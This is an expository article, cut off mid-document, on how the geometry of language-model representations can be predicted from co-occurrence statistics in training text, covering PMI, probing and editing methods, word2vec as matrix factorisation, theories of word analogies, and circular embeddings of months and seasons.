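# Predicting a Model's Internal Representations from the Statistics of Its Training Data

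## What would it mean to predict a representation from data?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. Internally, it turns each word, place name or date into a vector, a long list of numbers that serves as the model's representation of that input. An algorithm sets these numbers during training, adjusting the model over billions or trillions of words to improve its predictions. The resulting vectors are orderly. Those for cities contain their rough latitude and longitude, and those for the twelve months lie in a ring. Some researchers have discovered such patterns case by case in finished models, while several other groups have tried to derive them mathematically from the training text.

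If developers could predict a model's representations from its training data, they would know what to look for inside the model and how changing the training text would alter it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that these systems are hard to interpret or trust without an understanding of how their internal structure relates to training data. Such predictions could also help with safety. Developers can test for dangerous capabilities or unwanted goals only once a model exists, but by analyzing the data they could spot these risks before training it.

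### One sentence through a model

*Transformers*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2025), explains the transformer, the standard design for large language models, using the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. The model has one learned vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, so "it" has the same embedding in every sentence. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model examined in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and embeddings of 2,304 numbers each.

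Suppose the model has processed the text as far as "because it" and has to assign probabilities to the next token. At the position of "it" there is a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding together with information about its position. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. This description of transformers goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers.

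Each layer first uses attention to bring in information from earlier positions. The model uses three learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It takes the dot product of the query at "it" with the key at each position so far, divides by the square root of the query and key vectors' dimension, and converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values. In the textbook's illustration, the largest weights fall on "chicken" and "road", since "it" could refer to either. A feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. If training has gone well, "was" gets a high probability.

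Training repeats this at every position in an enormous text and adjusts all the matrices to make the actual next token more probable. No part of that objective is specifically about chickens, tiredness or what pronouns refer to. A left-to-right model can't use later words, so the vector at "it" is the same when the sentence ends "too wide" and "it" means the road. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that this vector might have aspects of both the chicken and the road. A token therefore has one embedding but a different representation in each context and at each layer, so a theory that correctly predicts the embeddings may still fail to predict the representations in later layers.

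### Counting which words meet

The simplest statistic that might predict such vectors is co-occurrence, or how often two words appear within the same short window of text. Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences among the 25,000 most frequent words in a 2.72-billion-word corpus of English Wikipedia. Their window reached 16 words in each direction, and closer pairs counted for more, with weights falling from 16 for an immediate neighbour to 1 for a word 16 places away.

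Raw counts mislead, because frequent words meet often by accident. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by setting the observed rate against chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / ( P(x) × P(y) ) ]

Suppose two words have probabilities 0.01 and 0.02. If they occurred independently, they would co-occur with probability 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. If their actual co-occurrence probability in the corpus is 0.0008, they co-occur four times as often as expected by chance, and their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. PMI is zero when two words co-occur exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative when they co-occur less often.

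The textbook's appendix, *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, has a toy table of Wikipedia counts that shows how much correcting for chance matters. "Information" and "data" co-occur 3,982 times in it, and "cherry" and "pie" only 442 times. But "cherry" and "pie" co-occur about 21 times as often as expected by chance, and "information" and "data" only about 7% more often. One weakness of PMI is that it tends to give very rare words very high values. Its negative values are also unreliable unless the corpus is huge. If two words each have a probability of one in a million, they would co-occur by chance with a probability of one in a trillion, and few corpora are large enough to show that the true probability is lower. PMI also ignores word order and gives a pair of words the same value in every sentence.

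### Looking inside a trained model

To check a theory built on such numbers, researchers need ways to examine a real model's vectors. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors, such as those for the 48 contiguous US states, varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the vectors along the top two or three directions often reveals a shape, and researchers don't have to specify in advance what to look for. But the largest variation may come from something uninteresting. When Karkada and colleagues applied this method to the states in Gemma 2 2B, the top component picked out names that take two tokens, such as West Virginia, and they left it out of their comparison with the map.

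A feature can also be important to a network's task but account for little of the variance in its representations. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned to classify inputs by two features, one a linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear. The network classified unseen inputs perfectly by both, but the linear feature accounted for over half of the variance in its representations and the nonlinear one for around 5%. A plot of the top components therefore showed clear clusters for the linear feature and no clear trace of the nonlinear one.

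A linear probe starts instead from a property the researcher chooses. It estimates the property as a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, with weights fitted on some inputs and tested on others. For a quantity such as latitude, the usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the estimates capture. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A probe can do well by memorising which word goes with which answer, so researchers also train it on a control task with random labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains. If the probe does equally well on the random labels, its score is not evidence that the vectors represent the concept.

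Even a sound probe leaves open where the information comes from. Probes on Meta's Llama-2-7B recover the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures with an R² of 0.78 to 0.88. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same kind of probe on static word embeddings, which reflect corpus statistics and involve no processing of context, and got 0.42 to 0.59. Static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which unlike word vectors distinguish people or places that share a name, reached about 0.8, matching Llama-2-7B on death years but not on places. Much of what the probes recover is coarse, since an estimate that uses only a place's country scores 0.96 or more. A good probe score therefore doesn't prove that a model has an inner map of the world. The results are encouraging for attempts to predict representations from data, because fixed word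 associations evidently supply a large part of what probes find in a transformer.

A probe also does not show that the model uses the information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes on these networks still distinguished past from present in new sentences about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with. When the embeddings started from random values instead, probe accuracy fell, from 84% to 60% in the simplest network.

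Researchers can test whether a model uses what it encodes by editing a representation in the middle of the computation. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) edit the vector for "Paris" while a model processes "Paris is part of". They subtract a direction that stands for "part of France" and add one for "part of Germany". The edit succeeds if the model then assigns Germany a higher probability than France. In Llama 3.1 8B, such edits succeeded 56% of the time, averaged over places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the researchers could read off the right category 80% of the time, but their edits worked in only 12% of cases.

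Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a probe that reads truth and falsehood in Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned set. Of the 100 features with the most weight in the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's own true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features from this overlap changed up to 27% of answers, while removing features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In middle layers, object vectors affected the count although probes could barely read it there. In final layers, probes read the count easily but edits had no effect.

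Interventions also have limits. A failed edit may only mean that the researcher picked the wrong direction, and a successful one shows that a direction can change the output, but not how the model normally produces it. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 of the shared features, 86 answers changed from true to false and only 4 from false to true. The features clearly affected the answers, but removing them pushed the model towards "false" regardless of the facts.

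### Four targets

"Predicting a representation" can therefore mean at least four things, which call for different tests.

| What one might predict | Example, for cities | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Which properties the model encodes | The vectors contain longitude | A probe that beats its controls on unseen cities |
| In what geometry | Longitude runs along one direction, and cities close on the map have close vectors | Comparison of calculated distances, angles and principal components with measured ones |
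| At what point in training | Longitude becomes readable early, street layout late | The same probe on copies of the model saved during training |
| Whether the model uses them | Longitude affects answers about time zones | Edits along the longitude direction, with random directions for comparison |

A theory can predict one property of a representation correctly and get another wrong. Someone who predicted that the network in *Representation biases* would encode both features could still have been wrong by a factor of ten about how much room each takes up. Shai and colleagues confirmed a predicted geometry in small transformers and found that it emerged gradually over training, but they state that they did not directly test whether the models use it to update their predictions. How a model uses a representation is the hardest property to predict from data, because it depends on what all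 the later layers do with the vector. It is also the property that matters most for a safety warning, since a model may well encode the concept of deception simply because people write about it.

### What goes into the prediction

A calculation done before looking at the model deserves more trust than an explanation fitted to a representation already observed, because a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit nearly any shape after the fact.

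A theory can predict a representation that has already been observed. Other researchers had seen the ring of months in language models before Karkada and colleagues derived it from Wikipedia counts, but the derivation still counts as a prediction because its adjustable parameters all came from the corpus, not from the model. The theory also implied a rate at which a probe's error should shrink as the probe receives more principal components. That rate could have been wrong, but word embeddings trained on Wikipedia matched it.

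Comparing a prediction with a model's activations can itself involve fitting. Shai and colleagues calculated belief states, the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of the process that generates the text. These formed a fractal pattern, and the researchers used regression to search a 64-dimensional residual stream for a flat slice that matched it. A flexible enough search might find a match in noise, so they repeated the regression with the predicted points shuffled among the inputs, and the pattern collapsed to the centre.

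Some forecasts do not come from data alone, because they need an existing model to process the data. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) predicts how a model's accuracy changes over training on 26 tasks that combine simpler skills. For each task, it uses how closely the model's internal vector for that task resembles its vectors for other tasks, and how accuracy on those other tasks changed over training. The R² was between 0.67 and 0.84, depending on the model. A developer might use the last model to forecast the next one in this way, and for practical purposes that may be enough. But this would not show that the text alone determines the outcome, because the older model's vectors also depend on its architecture and training procedure. And if the older model lacks an ability entirely, its vectors may have nothing to compare.

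## How do word counts fix the geometry of word embeddings?

Word embeddings are the simplest representations to derive from text, because each word has one vector regardless of the sentence it appears in, and training uses only pairs of nearby words. The two classic programs for producing them are word2vec (Mikolov et al., 2013) and GloVe (Pennington et al., 2014).

Word2vec, in its most studied form, gives every word two vectors: a word vector for when it is the centre word and a context vector for when it is a neighbour. Training goes through the text pair by pair, adjusting the vectors to distinguish real pairs of neighbouring words from random ones. When "pie" appears near "cherry", the program takes the dot product of the word vector for "cherry" and the context vector for "pie", converts it into a probability that the pair is real, and adjusts both vectors to raise that probability.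 It then draws a few context words at random, such as "senate" and "violin", and adjusts the vectors to lower the probability that each forms a real pair with "cherry".

GloVe starts from a finished table of co-occurrence counts. It fits the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a learned constant for each word, approximates the logarithm of the pair's count. The fit gives more weight to errors on frequent pairs. The learned constants can account for how common each word is, so GloVe's dot products also measure association, not raw frequency.

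### The matrix behind word2vec

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out in 2014 what word2vec's dot products converge to. Suppose a pair of words turns up N times in the real text and R times among the random draws, and let x be the pair's dot product. The part of the training objective that concerns this pair is

N log σ(x) + R log σ(−x), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

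This is largest when e^x = N/R. If the program draws k random words for every real one, R is k times the number of co-occurrences expected by chance, so the best dot product is

x = log(N/R) = PMI − log k.

Two words that co-occur four times as often as chance have a PMI of log 4, or 1.39. With k = 1, the program trains on four real examples of the pair for every random one, so the best estimate of the probability that an example is real is 0.8, and the best dot product equals the PMI. With k = 5, there are four real examples for every five random ones, and the best dot product falls to log(4/5), or −0.22.

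If the word vectors are the rows of one matrix and the context vectors are the columns of another, the product of the two matrices contains every dot product between a word vector and a context vector. At the optimum, this product equals the PMI matrix with log k subtracted from each entry. Word2vec therefore factorises a matrix of corpus statistics without ever building it.

The derivation assumes that every dot product can take its best value independently of the others. Real embeddings have far too few dimensions for that. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, giving a matrix of about 36 billion entries, and their vectors had at most 1,000 dimensions. Training therefore has to compromise between entries, and the PMI result doesn't determine which compromise it reaches.

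One candidate is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the closest approximation of a given size when every entry counts equally. Levy and Goldberg first subtracted log k from the PMI values, then replaced negative values with zero because PMI is minus infinity for pairs that never co-occur. The resulting vectors ranked word similarity about as well as word2vec's. But on 7,118 grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", the best SVD vectors got 44.8% right and the best word2vec vectors got 62.7%. Levy and Goldberg suspected that the difference came from weighting, since word2vec, unlike SVD, tolerates larger errors on rare pairs.

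A direct comparison of vectors also found a loose fit. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) compares the trained vector of each of the ten thousand most frequent words in the text8 corpus with a vector calculated linearly from the word's PMI values. The correlations were mostly between 0.5 and 0.8.

### Solving a close relative exactly

Before the work on months and US states, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) found a better answer in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. They simplified word2vec's training objective and solved it for short vectors from the start, instead of solving the original problem for vectors of unlimited length and compressing the solution afterwards.

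Word2vec's loss for a pair of words i and j is a sum of two logarithmic terms. One has weight P_ij, the probability that the words co-occur, and the other has weight P_i P_j, the probability expected by chance. For small dot products x, each logarithm is close to a quadratic, and up to constants the loss becomes

P_ij (x²/4 − x) + P_i P_j (x²/4 + x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of x, which is the pair's entry in a new target matrix:

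M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

The numerator of M* is the excess of real co-occurrence over chance, and the denominator is the average of real and chance co-occurrence. For the pair that co-occurs four times as often as chance, M* is 3 divided by 2.5, or 1.2, while the PMI is 1.39. In general, PMI equals M* + M*³/12 plus smaller terms, so the two nearly agree for moderate associations. They differ more at the extremes. A pair that never co-occurs has an M* of −2 instead of minus infinity, and no pair's M* can exceed 2. A least-squares fit to PMI uses much of its capacity on pairs that almost never co-occur, a problem that M* removes.

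The second simplification is to give all pairs equal weight in the loss, and to use the same vector for a word in both its roles. The total loss is then the squared difference between M* and the table of dot products, and its minimum has a known form. Any symmetric matrix splits into a sum of patterns. Each pattern, or eigenvector, assigns one number to every word, and a corresponding eigenvalue measures how much the pattern contributes to the matrix. The best embeddings with d dimensions use the d patterns with the largest eigenvalues. If v_k(i) is the number that pattern k assigns to word i, and λ_k is its eigenvalue, the embedding of word i is

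w_i = ( √λ_1 v_1(i), √λ_2 v_2(i), …, √λ_d v_d(i) ).

Training may produce a rotated version of these vectors, but rotation doesn't change the distances or angles between them. The corpus counts therefore determine the whole geometry, including the principal components of the embeddings, which are the top eigenvectors of M*.

On Wikipedia, word2vec's early components have recognisable themes. The words closest to the first are personal names such as "jones", "scott" and "gary", which are typical of biographies. The second component relates to government ("council", "national", "established"), the third to geography ("adjacent", "located", "road") and the eleventh to warfare. By the hundredth, the closest words include "il", "northern", "worker" and "oak", which have no obvious theme.

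The same mathematics gives the order of learning. If the embeddings start out very small, each component grows along an S-shaped curve, independently of the others, from its starting strength s² up to its eigenvalue λ. The time it takes is roughly

τ = (1/λ) ln(λ/s²).

Suppose two components start at a strength of 0.001 and have eigenvalues of 10 and 5. They are learned at times of about 0.92 and 1.70, so the weaker one takes almost twice as long. In a run on Wikipedia, biography and government therefore appear first, and finer distinctions follow. Stopping training early also has the same effect as using shorter vectors, because the embeddings then contain only the components learned so far.

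The order in which a model learns its components depends on the loss as well as the data. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the matrix view to a simplified model that predicts the next token. That model learned all its components at the same time when trained with a suitably weighted squared loss.

### How well the calculation matches

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and embeddings of 200 numbers each. They compared trained word2vec vectors with vectors trained on the simplified loss and vectors calculated directly from the counts. Their benchmarks were Google's set of analogies and WordSim353, which compares the embeddings' ranking of word pairs by similarity with human judgements.

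| Embeddings | Google analogies solved | Correlation with human similarity rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec, trained | 68.0% | 0.698 |
| Simplified loss, trained | 65.1% | 0.682 |
| Calculated from M* | 66.3% | 0.683 |
| Calculated from PMI, negatives set to zero | 50.6% | 0.690 |
| Calculated from PMI | 8.4% | 0.221 |

The M* vectors, which are calculated without training, score within two points of word2vec on analogies. Building and factorising the matrix took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. Different vectors could in principle get equal scores, and the similarity rankings barely separate three of the methods, so the researchers also compared the components themselves. Word2vec's components lined up closely with those of the simplified model, and much less closely with those from PMI with its negative values set to zero.

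The proof assumes the quadratic approximation, equal weights for all pairs, very small starting vectors, and training in infinitely small steps on the whole corpus at once. The last two are mathematical conveniences, and the predicted learning curves matched experiments that violated both. The derivation for random starting vectors is not yet a full proof, but the researchers expect that someone can make it rigorous.

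The first two assumptions change the algorithm. When Karkada and colleagues introduced them one at a time, the quadratic approximation hardly changed how the components grew. Equal weighting mattered more and produced the clean step-by-step learning, whereas in ordinary word2vec the components mix slightly as they grow. The approximation works as well as it does partly because word2vec already reduces the influence of very frequent words, for example by skipping many occurrences of "the". The theory does not cover arbitrary weights, because finding the best short vectors for a generally weighted matrix is computationally intractable.

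### Why king − man + woman lands near queen

Word2vec became famous for its vector arithmetic. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the closest other word is often "queen". If the relation is exact, the four vectors form a parallelogram, so the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen". Training doesn't directly reward this parallelogram, because it uses only pairs of words.

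Pennington and colleagues designed GloVe around a conjecture about when it happens. The analogy should hold if, for every word w in the vocabulary,

p(w | king) / p(w | queen) = p(w | man) / p(w | woman),

where p(w | king) is the probability of finding w near "king". If "beard" is five times as common near "king" as near "queen", it must also be five times as common near "man" as near "woman". "Throne" may be common near both royal words and rare near the other two, as long as both ratios come out the same.

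Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved the conjecture for word2vec vectors that reproduce the PMI matrix exactly. Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences:

PMI(w, king) − PMI(w, queen) = PMI(w, man) − PMI(w, woman).

Each PMI is the dot product of a word's vector with the context vector of w, plus a constant that cancels. So the context vector of w has a dot product of zero with the vector (king − queen) − (man − woman). If this holds for every w, and the context vectors span the space, that vector must be zero, so the four word vectors form a parallelogram. Conversely, exact analogies imply equal ratios.

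They also derived a condition on the pairs alone. Their statistic, the co-occurrence shifted PMI or csPMI, is

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) = log [ p(x | y) p(y | x) ].

Under certain assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as their co-occurrence shifted pointwise mutual information (csPMI) rises. The four word vectors in an analogy form a parallelogram, whose opposite sides have equal length, so "king" and "queen" must have the same csPMI as "man" and "woman", and "king" and "man" the same as "queen" and "woman". The four vectors must also lie in one plane. Together these conditions are necessary and sufficient for an analogy.

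The assumptions are demanding. The vectors must reproduce the PMI matrix exactly, the word vectors must be scaled copies of the context vectors, and every word in the analogy must be equally likely to reappear in its own neighbourhood. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) objects that real embeddings have far fewer dimensions than they would need to reproduce the matrix exactly, that the equal-likelihood assumption is false in general, and that csPMI has no clear meaning. The thesis favours the rival account in *Analogies Explained* (2019), which explains analogies through sets of words that paraphrase each other and includes explicit terms for the errors. Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that the paraphrase account came without systematic evidence that it holds in practice.

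The evidence for csPMI is moderate. Across randomly chosen word pairs in Wikipedia, its correlation with squared distance had a magnitude of 0.50, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that families of analogies were easier to solve when csPMI varied less from pair to pair, with a correlation of −0.70. Capitals of well-known countries had a variance of 0.35 and an accuracy of 95.4%, while currencies had a variance of 4.0 and an accuracy of 9.2%. But a country and its currency rarely appear together, with a median of 19 times in the corpus, compared with 3,436.5 for a country and its capital. Rarity alone makes both csPMI and the vectors noisy. Some families also break the pattern. US cities and their states had a higher variance than past tenses (3.0 compared with 1.0) but also a higher accuracy (74.4% compared with 65.1%).

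### Words as lists of attributes

Neither condition explains why English text should have equal ratios. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, propose that each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not royal and feminine or masculine, and that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others. The PMI is log M, where M is the ratio of two words' actual to chance co-occurrence. In the simplest version of their model, each attribute k multiplies M by 1 + s_k if the two words agree on it and by 1 − s_k if they differ, where s_k is the attribute's strength, between 0 and 1.

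Four words and two attributes are enough to see the consequences. Let a_1 be −1 for a masculine word and +1 for a feminine one, and let a_2 be −1 for a common word and +1 for a royal one. Use b_1 and b_2 in the same way for the other word of the pair. Logarithms turn the product of factors into a sum, so apart from a constant that is the same for every pair,

log M = γ_1 a_1 b_1 + γ_2 a_2 b_2, with γ_k = ½ log[(1 + s_k) / (1 − s_k)].

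The sum on the right is a dot product of two short vectors:

| Word | Gender coordinate | Royalty coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| man | −√γ_1 | −√γ_2 |
| woman | +√γ_1 | −√γ_2 |
| king | −√γ_1 | +√γ_2 |
| queen | +√γ_1 | +√γ_2 |

The words sit at the corners of a rectangle. King − man + woman has a gender coordinate of −√γ_1 + √γ_1 + √γ_1 = +√γ_1 and a royalty coordinate of √γ_2 + √γ_2 − √γ_2 = +√γ_2. These are exactly the coordinates of "queen". The result holds for any attribute strengths. If s is 0.6 for gender and 0.8 for royalty, the rectangle measures about 1.67 by 2.10, and stronger attributes make it larger.

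Factorising M itself, without the logarithm, adds a component that disrupts the analogy. M for these four words is a Kronecker product, meaning it consists of four copies of the two-by-two gender matrix, each multiplied by one entry of the royalty matrix. The eigenvectors of such a product are products of the eigenvectors of its parts, and the eigenvalues multiply too. The four eigenvalues are 4, 4s_1, 4s_2 and 4s_1s_2. The first belongs to a pattern that is the same for every word, the next two to gender and royalty, and the fourth to gender times royalty, which is +1 for "man" and "queen" and −1 for "woman" and "king". In that fourth pattern, king − man + woman equals −3, while "queen" is +1. With the strengths above, including this component puts the computed point closer to "king" than to "queen".

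With only the first three components, even M gives a perfect analogy. In a larger vocabulary, though, product patterns can be stronger than real attributes. If three attributes have strengths 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product of the first two has strength 0.72, so it enters the embedding before the third attribute. Taking the logarithm removes all the product patterns, however many attributes there are. The matrix then has one component per attribute plus at most one more, and every analogy is exact.

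Word2vec's effective target, M*, is close to log M except for word pairs that occur together much more or much less often than expected by chance, so embeddings trained on real text should behave more like the logarithmic case.

### Accuracy by dimension on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues checked these claims on Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words, using the Google benchmark of 19,544 analogies, which they divide into 13 families. They calculated embeddings from M and from log M, adding a small constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and varied the number of eigenvectors. With log M, accuracy rose over the first eigenvectors and then levelled off. M did worse throughout. The model produced the same pattern in simulated vocabularies with eight attributes. Log M solved every analogy once the embeddings had eight dimensions, while M lost accuracy at higher dimensions if the strengths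 of the attributes varied widely.

The model matches the data only in shape. The researchers did not work out from the text which attributes English words have or how strong they are, so the model cannot predict how many analogies about currencies or plurals should succeed. They also built it to explain several facts that were already known, including the advantage of log M. The model does better than an older theory that spreads word meanings evenly in all directions of a space, because even spacing would make the eigenvalues of the PMI matrix nearly equal, and on Wikipedia they vary widely.

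Exact rectangles would also require every attribute to act independently and every combination of attributes to have its own word, but the conclusions still hold when both conditions are far from met. The attribute components grow in proportion to the number of words, while the contribution of random errors in the matrix entries grows only with its square root, so the attributes stand out from the noise in a large vocabulary. In one simulation with twelve attributes, the researchers kept only 15% of the 4,096 possible words, which discards more than 97% of the matrix, and added noise to the rest. The analogies still worked well once the embeddings had twelve dimensions.

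On real text, extra dimensions add both signal and noise. Karkada and colleagues took about 30 word pairs from a single family, such as "went" and "going", and calculated each pair's difference vector from M*. In a perfect analogy, all the differences would be identical, but these looked like one shared vector plus random noise. For verb tenses, a few top components carried most of the shared vector, and several of these related to history or change over time. Adding components captured more of the shared vector at first, but later added mostly noise. Families with a higher peak signal-to-noise ratio had higher analogy scores.

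Benchmark accuracy can stay high despite this decay. As dimensions increase, Japan + (Paris − France) moves further from "Tokyo", but it also moves further from the other candidate words, so "Tokyo" often remains the nearest. Accuracy measures only whether the correct word is nearest, so a high score does not show that the four words form anything close to a parallelogram.

### Deleting the pairs

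Word embeddings might capture analogies because the training text states the relation. For example, sentences that mention both Lisbon and Portugal might teach the model what a capital is. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested this by deleting every sentence that contained both words of any pair in a relation and retraining word2vec from scratch. They used a variant that predicts a word from its neighbours, with 300 dimensions, on a large collection of web text.

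Deleting sentences also makes the individual words rarer, so in a second version the researchers replaced each deleted sentence with two new ones, each containing one word of the pair. In a stricter version, they deleted any sentence containing two words from the relation's whole vocabulary, so that even mismatched words such as Lisbon and France never appeared in the same sentence.

| Relation | Full text | Pairs deleted | Deleted and replaced | Any two words deleted |
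|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family (king, queen) | 91.1% | 85.0% | 82.0% | 69.8% |
| Nationality (Greece, Greek) | 86.4% | 80.2% | 81.7% | 81.3% |
| World capitals | 49.4% | 31.3% | 32.7% | 30.1% |
| US city and state | 14.1% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 8.6% |
| Average of six Google relations | 51.9% | 43.7% | 43.9% | 41.2% |

Most of the ability survives without the sentences that pair the words, so those sentences cannot be its main source. Chiang and colleagues call the loss marginal, which is fair for nationalities, but accuracy on world capitals fell by more than a third. Replacing the removed sentences with others recovered little of that loss, so most of it came from losing the pairings rather than from the words becoming less frequent.

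Korchinski and colleagues' model explains why the arithmetic can survive the deletion of word pairs. "King" and "queen" get their positions from their associations with thousands of other words, such as "throne", "he" and "she", and deleting the pair changes only one entry in each word's row. With d attributes there are 2^d words, and removing all the pairs of one relation disturbs the matrix by an amount on the order of the square root of 2^d, while the attribute components are on the order of 2^d. When the researchers set these entries to zero in the Wikipedia PMI matrix, as though the paired words co-occurred at exactly the chance rate, accuracy hardly changed. Deleting whole sentences also removes evidence about every other word in them, which may be one reason why Chiang and colleagues saw larger losses.

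The experiment also counts against csPMI as an explanation of why real analogies hold. When two words never appear together, their csPMI is minus infinity, and the theorem would put their vectors infinitely far apart. The probability-ratio condition is a better explanation, because deleting the pairs disturbs it for only a few of the words w in the vocabulary.

### Where the arithmetic fails

Capitals and gendered nouns are favourable examples. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, introduced BATS, a broader benchmark, partly to address weaknesses in Google's set. Chiang and colleagues' full-text embeddings averaged 18.3% on BATS's semantic relations, compared with 51.9% on Google's. On BATS, they scored 71.6% on countries and capitals and 48.0% on male and female words, but only 3.6% on animals and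 their young, 3.3% on animals and their shelters, 2.9% on wholes and their parts, and 1.8% on English cities and their counties.

In many of these misses, the correct word was still nearby. The correct part of a whole was among the 50 closest words 49.8% of the time. So the embeddings often place related words in the same region without a consistent offset between them. Scoring also explains a small part of the misses, since Chiang and colleagues accepted only the first answer that BATS lists. But closeness alone can also raise analogy scores. They cite earlier work in which simple nearest-neighbour searches, with no proper analogy step, were competitive on the Google categories.

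The attribute model suggests a reason for the pattern. "Actor" and "actress" plausibly differ in only one attribute. "Horse" and "stable" differ in many, and these are not the same ones that separate "ant" from "anthill", so the two pairs do not share a vector offset.

Words with several meanings also cause problems, because the counts combine all of a word's senses, such as a river bank and a bank that lends money. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that "open" is to "closed" as "high" is to "low" is a sensible analogy, but it is unlikely to work because all four words have many senses. Korchinski and colleagues list multiple meanings as a limitation of their model, along with attributes that form hierarchies (only animals can be mammals, for example). Months and years need a different treatment because their regularity is a symmetry under shifts in time, not a set of yes-or-no attributes.

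## Why do months form a circle and years a curve?

Korchinski and colleagues' model explains analogies with yes-or-no attributes, but a month or a year has a position in time. In language models, the vectors for such words form shapes that reflect these positions. Engels and colleagues reported in 2025 that Mistral 7B arranges the days of the week in one circle and the months in another, both in calendar order. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lie along an open curve. Gurnee and Tegmark had found a year earlier that linear probes can read the coordinates of places and the dates of events from a model's vectors.

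*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots the Mistral vectors in three dimensions instead of two, and both circles bend up and down along the third. The curve of years also bends through several dimensions. Researchers call these bends ripples.

Karkada and colleagues derive the circles, curves and readable maps from one regularity in text, which they call translation symmetry. How strongly two words are associated depends only on the distance between them on the calendar, timeline or map. For example, January and February are associated about as strongly as November and December.

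### Four seasons by hand

The principal components of word embeddings are the top eigenvectors of the association matrix M*, and four words are few enough to find these by hand. Suppose M* has a value of 1 for each season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Spring | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
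| Summer | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it, shifted one place to the right. A pattern of four numbers is an eigenvector if multiplying it by the matrix only rescales it. Take the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0). Winter's row gives 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, spring's gives 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, summer's gives −0.4 − 1 = −1.4, and autumn's gives 0. The result is the same pattern multiplied by 1.4. The other three patterns work in the same way:

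| Pattern (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue | Effect on the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | Shifts all four seasons equally |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1.4 | First axis of the circle |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1.4 | Second axis of the circle |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.2 | Ripple |

Principal component analysis starts by subtracting the average vector, which removes the first pattern. Scaling each remaining pattern to length one and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the embeddings. The two patterns with eigenvalue 1.4 put winter at (0.84, 0), spring at (0, 0.84), summer at (−0.84, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.84), which are evenly spaced points on a circle. The last pattern raises winter and summer by 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. The circle accounts for 2.8 of the remaining 3.0 units of variance, or 93%.

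### Why the eigenvectors are waves

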